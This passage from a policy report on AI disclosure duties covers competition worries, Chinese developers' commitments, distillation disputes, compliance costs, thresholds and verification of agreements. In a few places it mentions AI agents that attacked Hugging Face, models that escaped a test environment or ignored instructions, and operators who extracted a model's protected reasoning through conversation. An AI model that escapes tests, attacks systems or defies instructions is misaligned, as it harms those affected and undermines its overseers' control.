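Gomez published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that its risks are real, but he opposed a handful of dominant companies setting the world's safety standards and deciding how fast the technology progresses while asking for relief from competition law. He called this a cartel.

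He drew one precedent from credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria that would let other firms qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Companies paid these firms to rate their securities. The firms then gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those ratings contributed to the financial crisis.

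The comparison with rating firms fits some proposals better than others. Hassabis's standards body would depend on money from the companies it reviews, as the rating firms did. METR does not, although Anthropic itself chose METR. The example is mainly a reason to avoid a closed list of evaluators, and it does not show that banks would have been safer if nobody had examined the securities. A regulator could publish criteria and admit any evaluator that met them, without reducing what developers disclose.

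Gomez's second precedent was the exemption from competition rules that European carmakers won in 1985. They had argued that cars were complex, safety-critical machines, so manufacturers should control who could sell and service them. In both cases, a sound safety argument helped a few companies or their chosen partners keep others out.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) made the economic argument more directly. Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators and wants governments to require them of its competitors. Accepting them alone adds to Anthropic's costs, but requiring them of everyone may hurt weaker competitors more. If compliance cost each developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion and 5% at one with sales of $200 million. The Townhall column preferred liability because it grows with what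 a company's products do, while the cost of an audit is largely fixed.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, made the "moat-digging" remark about an antitrust exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Lina Khan, his predecessor under Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, so this suspicion exists in both parties.

The leading laboratories have a partial answer. Amodei and OpenAI's Chris Lehane both want to exempt small developers, which would remove the cost for most start-ups. Infocom reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require laboratories to submit new models to independent assessors. Companies have less control over the duty if Congress writes it. Neither the exemption nor the bill helps a developer that is large enough to fall under the rules but earns far less than OpenAI. Cohere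 could end up in that position, since its planned merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha would create a company worth about $20 billion.

Gomez benefits if customers distrust his American competitors, but he is more favourable to international rules than the word "cartel" suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that after the G7 summit in June, he said leaders and AI executives largely agreed that democracies need to coordinate standards and regulation. According to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), he told an investment conference in Toronto in September that solutions would come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, and that countries should confront the risks together. He might well accept a duty to report to governments if governments wrote the rules. His objection applies most clearly to the standards body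 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to launch without federal oversight.

### Nvidia, Meta and the open-weight developers

Companies that publish their models' weights have a further reason to be wary of international rules. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. The letter had 25 initial signatories, and Cohere joined soon afterwards. Anthropic was notably absent among the large AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported the signatories' argument that open weights make AI cheaper for companies and governments and give users more control over it.

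The letter defends the release of weights and is not a position on incident reporting. Neither Nvidia nor Meta seems to have explained in detail what it would accept in an international reporting agreement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter on pacing, but he did so as an individual. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because the people who run them need chips.

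Developers of open-weight models have a case against some disclosure duties. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can watch for misuse, report it and shut the model off. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of these things reliably. If a criminal in another country used the model to attack a hospital, the developer might learn about it from the news. The developer could not meet a reporting deadline that ran from the incident itself, and an order to recall the model would achieve little.

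Open developers can also argue that they already disclose more than closed developers. Any university or government can test their published weights without signing a confidentiality agreement or waiting for an invitation. An international agreement could account for this by counting published weights as partial compliance while requiring closed developers to admit evaluators.

Published weights, however, do not show what went into the training data, what the company's own tests found, or whether an earlier version broke out of a test environment. The developer knows these things before release, while it still has full control of the model. The difficulty of monitoring downloaded models is therefore a good reason to limit duties after release, but not a special reason to excuse open-weight developers from disclosing what happened before release.

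## Chinese developers: published weights, domestic filing and international commitments

Several of China's leading developers publish the weights of their best models, which most American companies guard closely. Yet in June 2026 three of the largest had no published safety framework, which would reveal far less than the weights do. Chinese companies have signed general transparency pledges at home and file information with Chinese regulators, but foreign governments do not receive those filings.

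### What the companies have signed

Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the May 2024 summit. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, so their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai, but not Moonshot or Xiaomi. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, which is an industry consortium.

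On transparency, the signatories promised to disclose their safety governance measures and to explain clearly each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. They also promised to tell the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". A company could arguably keep that last promise with a paragraph in a service agreement, which many users accept without reading.

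The signatories also have to attack their own models before release to find flaws, but they do not have to publish the results. They promise to "identify and report" weaknesses in their infrastructure without specifying who should receive the reports. The text sets no deadlines and does not require companies to tell any government about an incident.

Singer found the Chinese and Seoul texts similar, sometimes word for word, except that the Seoul commitments centre on thresholds a company must not cross, while under the Chinese text each company is to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Signatories to the Chinese text never have to say publicly when they would stop, so outsiders have no definite standard to compare their conduct with.

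The Chinese pledge may still matter more in China than a voluntary commitment usually does. Singer noted that recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignored the pledge might later be legally required to meet similar terms.

An expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, followed in July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international AI safety discussions. The new text adds promises to assess the misuse of frontier systems and to share in global dialogues experience of identifying and controlling risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, led the work and said it would follow up with "disclosure actions" and testing.

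DeepSeek was absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Its absence may not mean much, because DeepSeek and other companies had reportedly described that same month how they were carrying out the first commitments.

The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft a national AI guideline whose principles include openness and transparency. The guideline is a reference document, so it imposes no reporting duty on them.

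### What the companies have published

Under the Seoul commitments, Z.ai should have published a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to 3 June, reports that Z.ai still had none, and neither did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers. Of the three companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire.

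Poor disclosure also occurs outside China. For information sharing, xAI received the same D as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral AI received the same D-minus as DeepSeek. The index did not cover Moonshot or Xiaomi, and neither seems to have published a safety framework of its own.

The more systematic Chinese risk evaluations come from institutions close to the state. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. That month CAICT released assessments of 15 open coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated nine of them medium risk, and that most of the test results CAICT reports are anonymous.

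According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT itself observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A foreign government worried about biological weapons could therefore read many Chinese test results without finding the information it needed.

The companies' practice may be changing. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, a Concordia AI researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

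Z.ai published the test scores behind its caution. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the figures at the time.

Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote in Delo that Z.ai and Concordia AI are also preparing a general scheme for such decisions. Green-zone models would be safe to publish in full. Yellow-zone models would need a staged release, with access for vetted researchers. The developer would suspend the release of a red-zone model until a review was complete. GLM-5.3's release looks much like a yellow-zone release. The scheme would be more useful to foreign governments if Z.ai published the test results that put a model in each zone.

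Chinese developers have published even less about incidents. None appears to have released anything comparable to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Z.ai runs a disclosure site listing more than 2,400 security flaws that it says its models have found, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the flaws are in other people's software, such as the Linux kernel, and the list does not cover misbehavior by Z.ai's own models.

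### What published weights reveal

Foreign governments have already used published weights to test Chinese models, which required no agreement with China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American testing institute finished assessing it on 8 July, CAISI (2026) reported. American and British testers also jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to Lawfare.

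The weights are much less informative about how the company made the model:

| Subject | What outsiders can learn from the weights | What only the developer can tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the released model performs on any test | What its unreleased models can do |
| Training data | Hints, such as passages the model has memorised | The sources, the filtering and any use of other models' outputs |
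| Safety tests | The results of tests they run themselves | Which tests the developer ran, and what it changed afterwards |
| Compute | The number of parameters, the learned numbers in the model | The amount of training data, the failed runs and the chips |
| Incidents | Almost nothing | Whether the model escaped a test or caused harm before release |

For example, nobody could reliably tell from GLM-5.2's weights whether its training compute exceeded the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A common rule of thumb puts the main training run at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. According to Forkast, GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, which makes about 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If Z.ai had trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below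 the EU level. With 50 trillion tokens, it would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

Technical reports and model cards published with a release fill some of these gaps. If a report gives the number of tokens, readers can do the calculation above, although the result may leave out experiments and failed runs. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists the software and settings used to test how well the model finds software flaws, so another laboratory can try to reproduce the score. OpenAI wants outside assessors to disclose similar information about testing. But this information concerns the model's capabilities, and a company can document its benchmarks carefully without describing any safety failures.

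### Whether open release counts as transparency

Open release is a strong form of transparency about the finished model, because the developer cannot choose who tests it. It also helps defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests.

The claim is weaker on timing. Government testers who start on release day may find a dangerous capability three weeks later, when thousands of people already have the file. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore argues that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows they can effectively reduce its risks. Under that rule, developers need the safety evidence before they release the weights,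 so publishing the weights cannot substitute for it.

Releasing a model's weights also weakens the usual commercial excuse for withholding other information about it. Competitors who already have GLM-5.3 would gain little from knowing that an earlier version had broken out of a test environment. They would gain more from details of the training data and methods, which a company may also want to keep private because of copyright claims or accusations of distillation. An agreement could therefore call for open developers to share their safety tests and incident reports without much commercial harm to them, while treating training data more cautiously.

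### What companies file in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can also require a provider to explain the source, scale, type and labelling of its training data, and how the algorithm works.

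An early draft would have required all sources of training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Officials did not put this requirement into effect, which would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Content is still a large part of the process. A technical standard has companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern prohibited content, discrimination, unfair business practices and people's legal rights.

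Chinese regulators can therefore demand some information that the published weights do not reveal, particularly about training data. But the interim measures do not cover research that a company keeps in-house, so a failure in an unreleased model may never appear in a filing. Separate cybersecurity rules require companies to report serious network incidents, in some cases within hours. These rules would probably cover a break-in by an AI agent, but not an agent that ignored its instructions without causing damage.

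Foreign governments do not see the filings, partly because the interim measures require officials to keep confidential any commercial or state secrets they learn while assessing or inspecting a service. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities also forbid giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Z.ai could thus warn an American software company about a flaw in its product, but apparently not the American government. The incident channel with the United States might carry some of this information if the two governments agree on what to send.

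Chinese authorities may not have the information a foreign government would ask for. Lee and Hedlin wrote in Delo that oversight is split between the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies, and that some of these agencies lack technical capacity. Many of the best-qualified experts work in private research institutes, which have no power to demand access to a company's strongest models or internal logs.

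EU law offers a more direct route to disclosure than Chinese filings do. A Chinese developer that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market must notify the Commission and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights. Open release exempts a company only from some of the documentation duties that apply to less powerful models.

Beijing could also reduce what foreigners learn from the weights. CNAS (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, including by barring public release. China introduced AI export controls that autumn, though Wagner and Lindblad, in *AI Safety in China*, did not expect them to end open-weight releases. If later rules ended those releases, foreign testers would lose their best source of information on Chinese models, with no reporting agreement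 to replace it.

### Replies to the American proposals

The companies have said very little publicly about the accusations of distillation. On 8 September 2026, American security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory on the practice. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

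China's Commerce Ministry answered instead. It called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* attributed similar criticism to "industry insiders", but the critic it named, Liu Wei, runs a university laboratory. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence when American officials made a similar charge against Moonshot in July. These responses do not show what the companies themselves would say, or whether they would open their training records to prove it.

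Their views on a US-led standards group are equally unclear. No Chinese developer appears to have responded publicly to OpenAI's September proposal, to Hassabis's standards body or to the prospect of exclusion from either. Their existing statements point towards openness in general. Z.ai promised "technical access without borders" when it released GLM-5.2, and the expanded Chinese commitments favour sharing experience of risk with other countries, but neither commits a company to reporting to a US-led body.

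Exclusion would probably hurt Chinese developers more through lost sales than through lost technology. A growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese camps. A Chinese developer that wanted to keep its foreign customers might accept common incident definitions or outside tests. It would have much less reason to if the group admitted only companies from allied countries, since disclosure would then have drawbacks for the developer without opening any market.

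## Does disclosure weaken a company against its competitors?

Companies disagree about which information is worth protecting; the Chinese developers, for example, publish their model weights. A disclosure helps a competitor only if the competitor can use it to build a better model, cut its costs, time a release or win customers. By that standard, publishing a safety framework hardly helps competitors at all, while publishing training code helps them a great deal. It is less clear how much they gain from test results and incident reports.

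### What companies publish and withhold

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored developers on their public disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 items, of which 34 concern how a company built its flagship model, 30 the model and its risks, and 36 what happens after release. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the six whose reports the researchers compiled from public documents, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into reporting.

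IBM scored 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that also sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 2023 level of 37. Much of the fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and several others became stricter. The 2025 index also added four companies that scored poorly, without which the average would have been about 49. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

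*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) gives a fairer comparison over time by scoring 41 releases of openly available models on the same 24 items about training. It compares each release with the previous one in the same family. Scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 over its last three releases. A lower score means that the newer documents explained less, not that the company withdrew the older ones.

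### What a competitor could do with each item

| Information | What a competitor could do with it | How many of the 13 companies disclosed it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Compare it with its own | 7 published risk thresholds |
| Evaluation results | Judge how advanced the model is | 12 published capability results; 4 published risk results at release |
| Incident reports | Quote them to customers, or avoid the same failure | Companies earned 43% of the points for monitoring after release, which includes incidents |
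| Training compute | Estimate costs and plan a similar run | 2 |
| Training data | Approach the same suppliers or copy the mixture | 5 gave the size; 1 named its licensed sources |
| Security measures | Very little, unless it wants to steal the model | 8 described how they prevent theft |
| Training code | Copy the method | 1 |
| Model weights | Run the model, and often modify it | 5 |

Fear of competitors does not easily explain the figures for evaluation results. Competitors can learn more about a model's commercial strength from its capability scores than from tests of whether it helps with pathogens. Yet almost every company publishes capability scores, because good ones attract customers. Companies publish fewer risk results, which Wan and colleagues suggested is because these could expose them to liability and lawsuits. Legal exposure can hurt a company, but it gives competitors no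 technical advantage.

Companies have a better case for withholding results from unreleased models, since a competitor might speed up its own release in response. But that information loses its value quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months between the best closed models and open ones. Competitors can also test a model themselves once it is on sale. A short delay before publication, or a confidential report to a regulator, would protect most of what the company stands to lose.

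Competitors would learn much more from a breakdown of compute spending than from a single total in FLOP. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for later training. A competitor planning a similar model would learn that the final pretraining run is only a fifth of the cost.

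Details of a company's training data and code are the most useful to a competitor. The competitor could use them to buy the same licensed collections, copy the ratio of code to ordinary text, and skip experiments that the first company had to pay for. Most of the international duties adopted so far require only a public summary of this information, which protects the parts a competitor would most want.

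Security disclosures are a counterexample to broad claims that companies need secrecy. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding other items, but both described their protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the point for that item. Wan and colleagues thought companies could disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

### What withholding proves

Withholding information shows that a company expects disclosure to hurt it, but not that disclosure would help a competitor. For training data, the likely harm includes copyright claims such as *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

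None of the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman examined came with the training code or an adequate breakdown of the data by subject. The developers had given away the finished models, so they cannot have withheld this information to protect them. They may have wanted to protect their methods for building the next ones, or to avoid lawsuits.

Wan and colleagues attributed much of the variation in disclosure to company choice, because IBM disclosed all 34 items about building its model while Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none. But IBM may have had little to lose by disclosing, since its 8-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier. The developers thought to use the most compute disclose the least about their compute. This pattern fits the information being more valuable at the frontier, but it also fits frontier developers having more to fear from lawsuits.

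Disclosure can also win customers. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing how they built their models. A bank that adds a model to its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data, while someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday probably doesn't.

### The distillation dispute

American developers accused competitors of distillation in 2026, but the alleged copying relied on the models' answers, which customers can get through the product. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a single account might have looked like a busy programmer's.

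OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek was using distillation to develop its next chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described a campaign dating back to at least early July. The operators manipulated the models in conversation and obtained their protected reasoning, the internal record a model makes while working through a task. They did this without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

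The US government made the broadest accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got access through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hid their identity, and premium subscriptions shared among teams. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) noted that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct attacks.

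These claims come from interested parties, and China's Commerce Ministry rejects them. The advisory also has inconsistent dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The damage estimate is also weakly sourced. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Hindustan Times article relaying Bloomberg, cites one anonymous source as saying that US officials estimate billions of dollars in lost annual profit.

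The same report said in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment. Sharing makes sense because a distillation campaign spread across several providers may look small to each of them. In this case, the companies expected that disclosing information to their closest competitors would strengthen their own position.

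None of these accusations involves a safety framework, an incident report or a regulator's file. Someone copying a model can get its answers for the price of a subscription, and has little use for a document describing how the developer tests it. But the dispute is weaker evidence about confidential reports, because regulators held few detailed ones until recently. A leaked report that described training methods could help a competitor.

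Some safety information would directly help copiers. The three agencies advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Public reports should therefore leave out how a company identifies suspected copiers.

A different duty could help the companies that say they were copied, by requiring developers to disclose which other models they used to make their own, including any they distilled. Only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed this. If a regulator could demand the information and fine a company for lying, the accused developers would have to formally confirm or deny the claim. American developers would have to disclose the same information about their own models.

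### The cost of compliance

Writing a disclosure report seems manageable even for a small company. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to answer all 100 items, with up to two more weeks on request, and AI21 Labs and Writer both did so. But one company that declined to take part said its team was too busy. A legal filing would also need more checking than a voluntary questionnaire.

The testing, monitoring and outside evaluation behind a report probably cost much more than writing it. A developer that already does this work would pay little extra under a disclosure duty, while one that has skipped it would have to pay for all of it. Part of what companies call the cost of disclosure is therefore the cost of safety work that governments want them to do anyway.

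Official estimates for other kinds of AI are a poor guide to compliance costs for frontier developers. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems, such as recruitment software, need far less testing than a frontier model. The Commission may also have had an interest in a low estimate, because the proposal was its own.

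If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, as supposed earlier, it would equal what IBM spent on Granite 3 8B and exceed the $7 million to $8 million that Writer said its model cost. Without a threshold, a duty that expensive would force many small developers to stop building models.

### Thresholds by compute and by revenue

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk depend mainly on training compute. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, uses both measures. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reserves its fullest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Four invented developers show how the results differ:

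| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Annual revenue | EU systemic-risk duties | California's fullest duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a specialised model | 6 × 10²³ | $50 million | No | No |
| Well-funded laboratory with its first product | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | Yes | No, only the lighter ones |
| Mid-sized developer | 3 × 10²⁵ | $600 million | Yes | No |
| Market leader | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |

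The first row uses the compute figure that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024, which is about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. So OpenAI is right that a threshold can spare small developers, though a company like AI21 Labs would still have the EU's basic documentation duties.

A compute threshold protects small companies less as training gets cheaper. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, 10¹⁵ operations per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, takes about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $5.6 million. Most runs would be less efficient and might cost two or three times as much. Writer reported spending $6 million on compute, so a company of its size could soon reach the threshold without becoming any richer.

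Revenue measures a developer's ability to pay better than compute does, but it is a poor measure of danger. The laboratory in the second row could have the most capable model in the world and almost no sales. A compute threshold can also miss a developer that distils another company's model, because it may need less compute to reach the same abilities. Using both measures, as California does, lets lawmakers require incident reports from every developer of a very large model and reserve the expensive duties for those that can afford them.

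The critics' fear of entrenchment is most justified for companies just above a revenue threshold. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would lose about 2% of it to the same $10 million cost. Lawmakers could reduce the difference by phasing duties in as revenue grows. But a threshold would not address Gomez's complaint, which is about who writes the rules.

The effect on competition also depends on the type of duty. In the index, the five Frontier Model Forum members scored worse than the other companies on disclosing how they built their models, but slightly better on matters such as usage policies. Wan and colleagues noted that large companies have more resources for writing policies. Rules that require long policy documents may therefore favour the largest developers, while a rule that requires a few facts, such as total training compute, should be nearly as easy for a small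 developer to follow.

### Two companies and a shared rule

A simple example tests OpenAI's argument that common standards would solve a collective-action problem. Suppose two similar developers each earn $100 million a year and are deciding whether to publish their safety failures. If only one publishes, customers think its model is less safe, and it loses $30 million of profit to the other. If both publish, customers have no reason to switch. Each company also saves $20 million when the other publishes, because it can avoid repeating the same failures.

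| | Company B publishes | Company B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company A publishes | A earns $120 million, B earns $120 million | A earns $70 million, B earns $150 million |
| Company A withholds | A earns $150 million, B earns $70 million | A earns $100 million, B earns $100 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $30 million more by withholding, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and earn $100 million each, although each would earn $120 million if both published. A rule requiring publication would make them better off if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeded $30 million. If regulators caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed $120 million.

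The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The companies have similar records.** If A has many more failures and loses $40 million of profit to B when both publish, A earns only $80 million and would rather keep the old arrangement.
- **The rule covers the main competitors.** If a third developer can stay silent and takes $25 million from each of the others, they end up with $95 million each.
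- **Compliance costs less than the benefit.** A cost above $20 million per company would wipe out the gain.
- **The reports are honest and useful.** If B can publish a flattering report without anyone noticing, A is back to disclosing alone. If the reports teach the companies nothing, the rule gives them no profit, though it may still protect the public.
- **Customers punish disclosure.** If they reward it, as some business customers seem to, each company may publish without a rule.

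The second assumption is the most doubtful internationally, because neither an American rule nor the EU's would cover a Chinese developer that sells in neither market. Even if a rule covered everyone, a company that knew its record was unusually bad would have good reason to lobby against the rule, and might cite competitiveness as its concern.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Since the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, researchers have had a chance to measure how disclosure affects companies. They could compare sales and contract renewals before and after companies disclosed serious incidents, and check whether customers moved to developers without the same duty. They would need to separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the incident, since customers may leave a company whose agents attacked someone however they learn about it. They could do this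 by comparing incidents that companies announced themselves with similar ones that victims or journalists revealed.

Regulators could check whether competitors use disclosed information by counting leaks from confidential files and investigating whether a competitor's product changed afterwards. Companies that claim a loss could show the regulator which item a competitor used and how. Independent accountants could measure compliance costs by recording staff hours and outside fees at companies of different sizes, excluding work that each company did before the law required it. A cluster of developers training just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would suggest that the duties cost enough to change their plans.

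These results could also help lawmakers choose between forms of disclosure. If companies lost customers after public reports but lost nothing after confidential ones, governments could keep the duty to report and publish less. If competitors gained from confidential reports too, the companies' objection would be much stronger, and regulators would have to collect less information or protect it better.

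## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

A regulator that receives a confidential report still has to check whether it is true, and the surest way is to inspect the company. If the regulator answers to a rival government, an inspection is also a good opportunity to steal the company's secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

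### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman modelled two states, one that could arm in secret and one that watches for signs of it. An agreement between them has to give the watching state a good enough chance of catching a cheat, but what that state learns must not give it too large a military advantage. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

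Without inspections, an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off a side that cheats successfully would be than one facing punishment, k is the cost of the programme, and δ discounts future gains. The left side is the reward a side that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

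If λ is 10%, G is 50 and k is 1, the temptation is 4, ignoring the discount. If spying alone would detect 20% of unfinished programmes, a cheat would lose the reward 28% of the time, so the agreement must save at least 14.3 to hold. If inspectors raised the detection rate to 80%, a saving of 4.9 would be enough.

Inspections make an agreement much easier to sustain if nothing else changes. But if the inspectors also learn where the inspected state is weak, that state would do worse in a conflict, so it has a reason to keep them out. As a result, there is sometimes no level of openness that both sides would accept.

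Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that the superpowers could monitor from outside.

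AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a weapons inspector can't leave with a missile. Permitted and forbidden activities are also hard to tell apart at a glance, because the same chips can serve customers and train new models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma states face when they want to curb competition over a military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

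### What inspectors would have to establish

Two papers describe in detail how AI inspections might work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed. It considers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, assumes that governments would spend billions of dollars on cheating.

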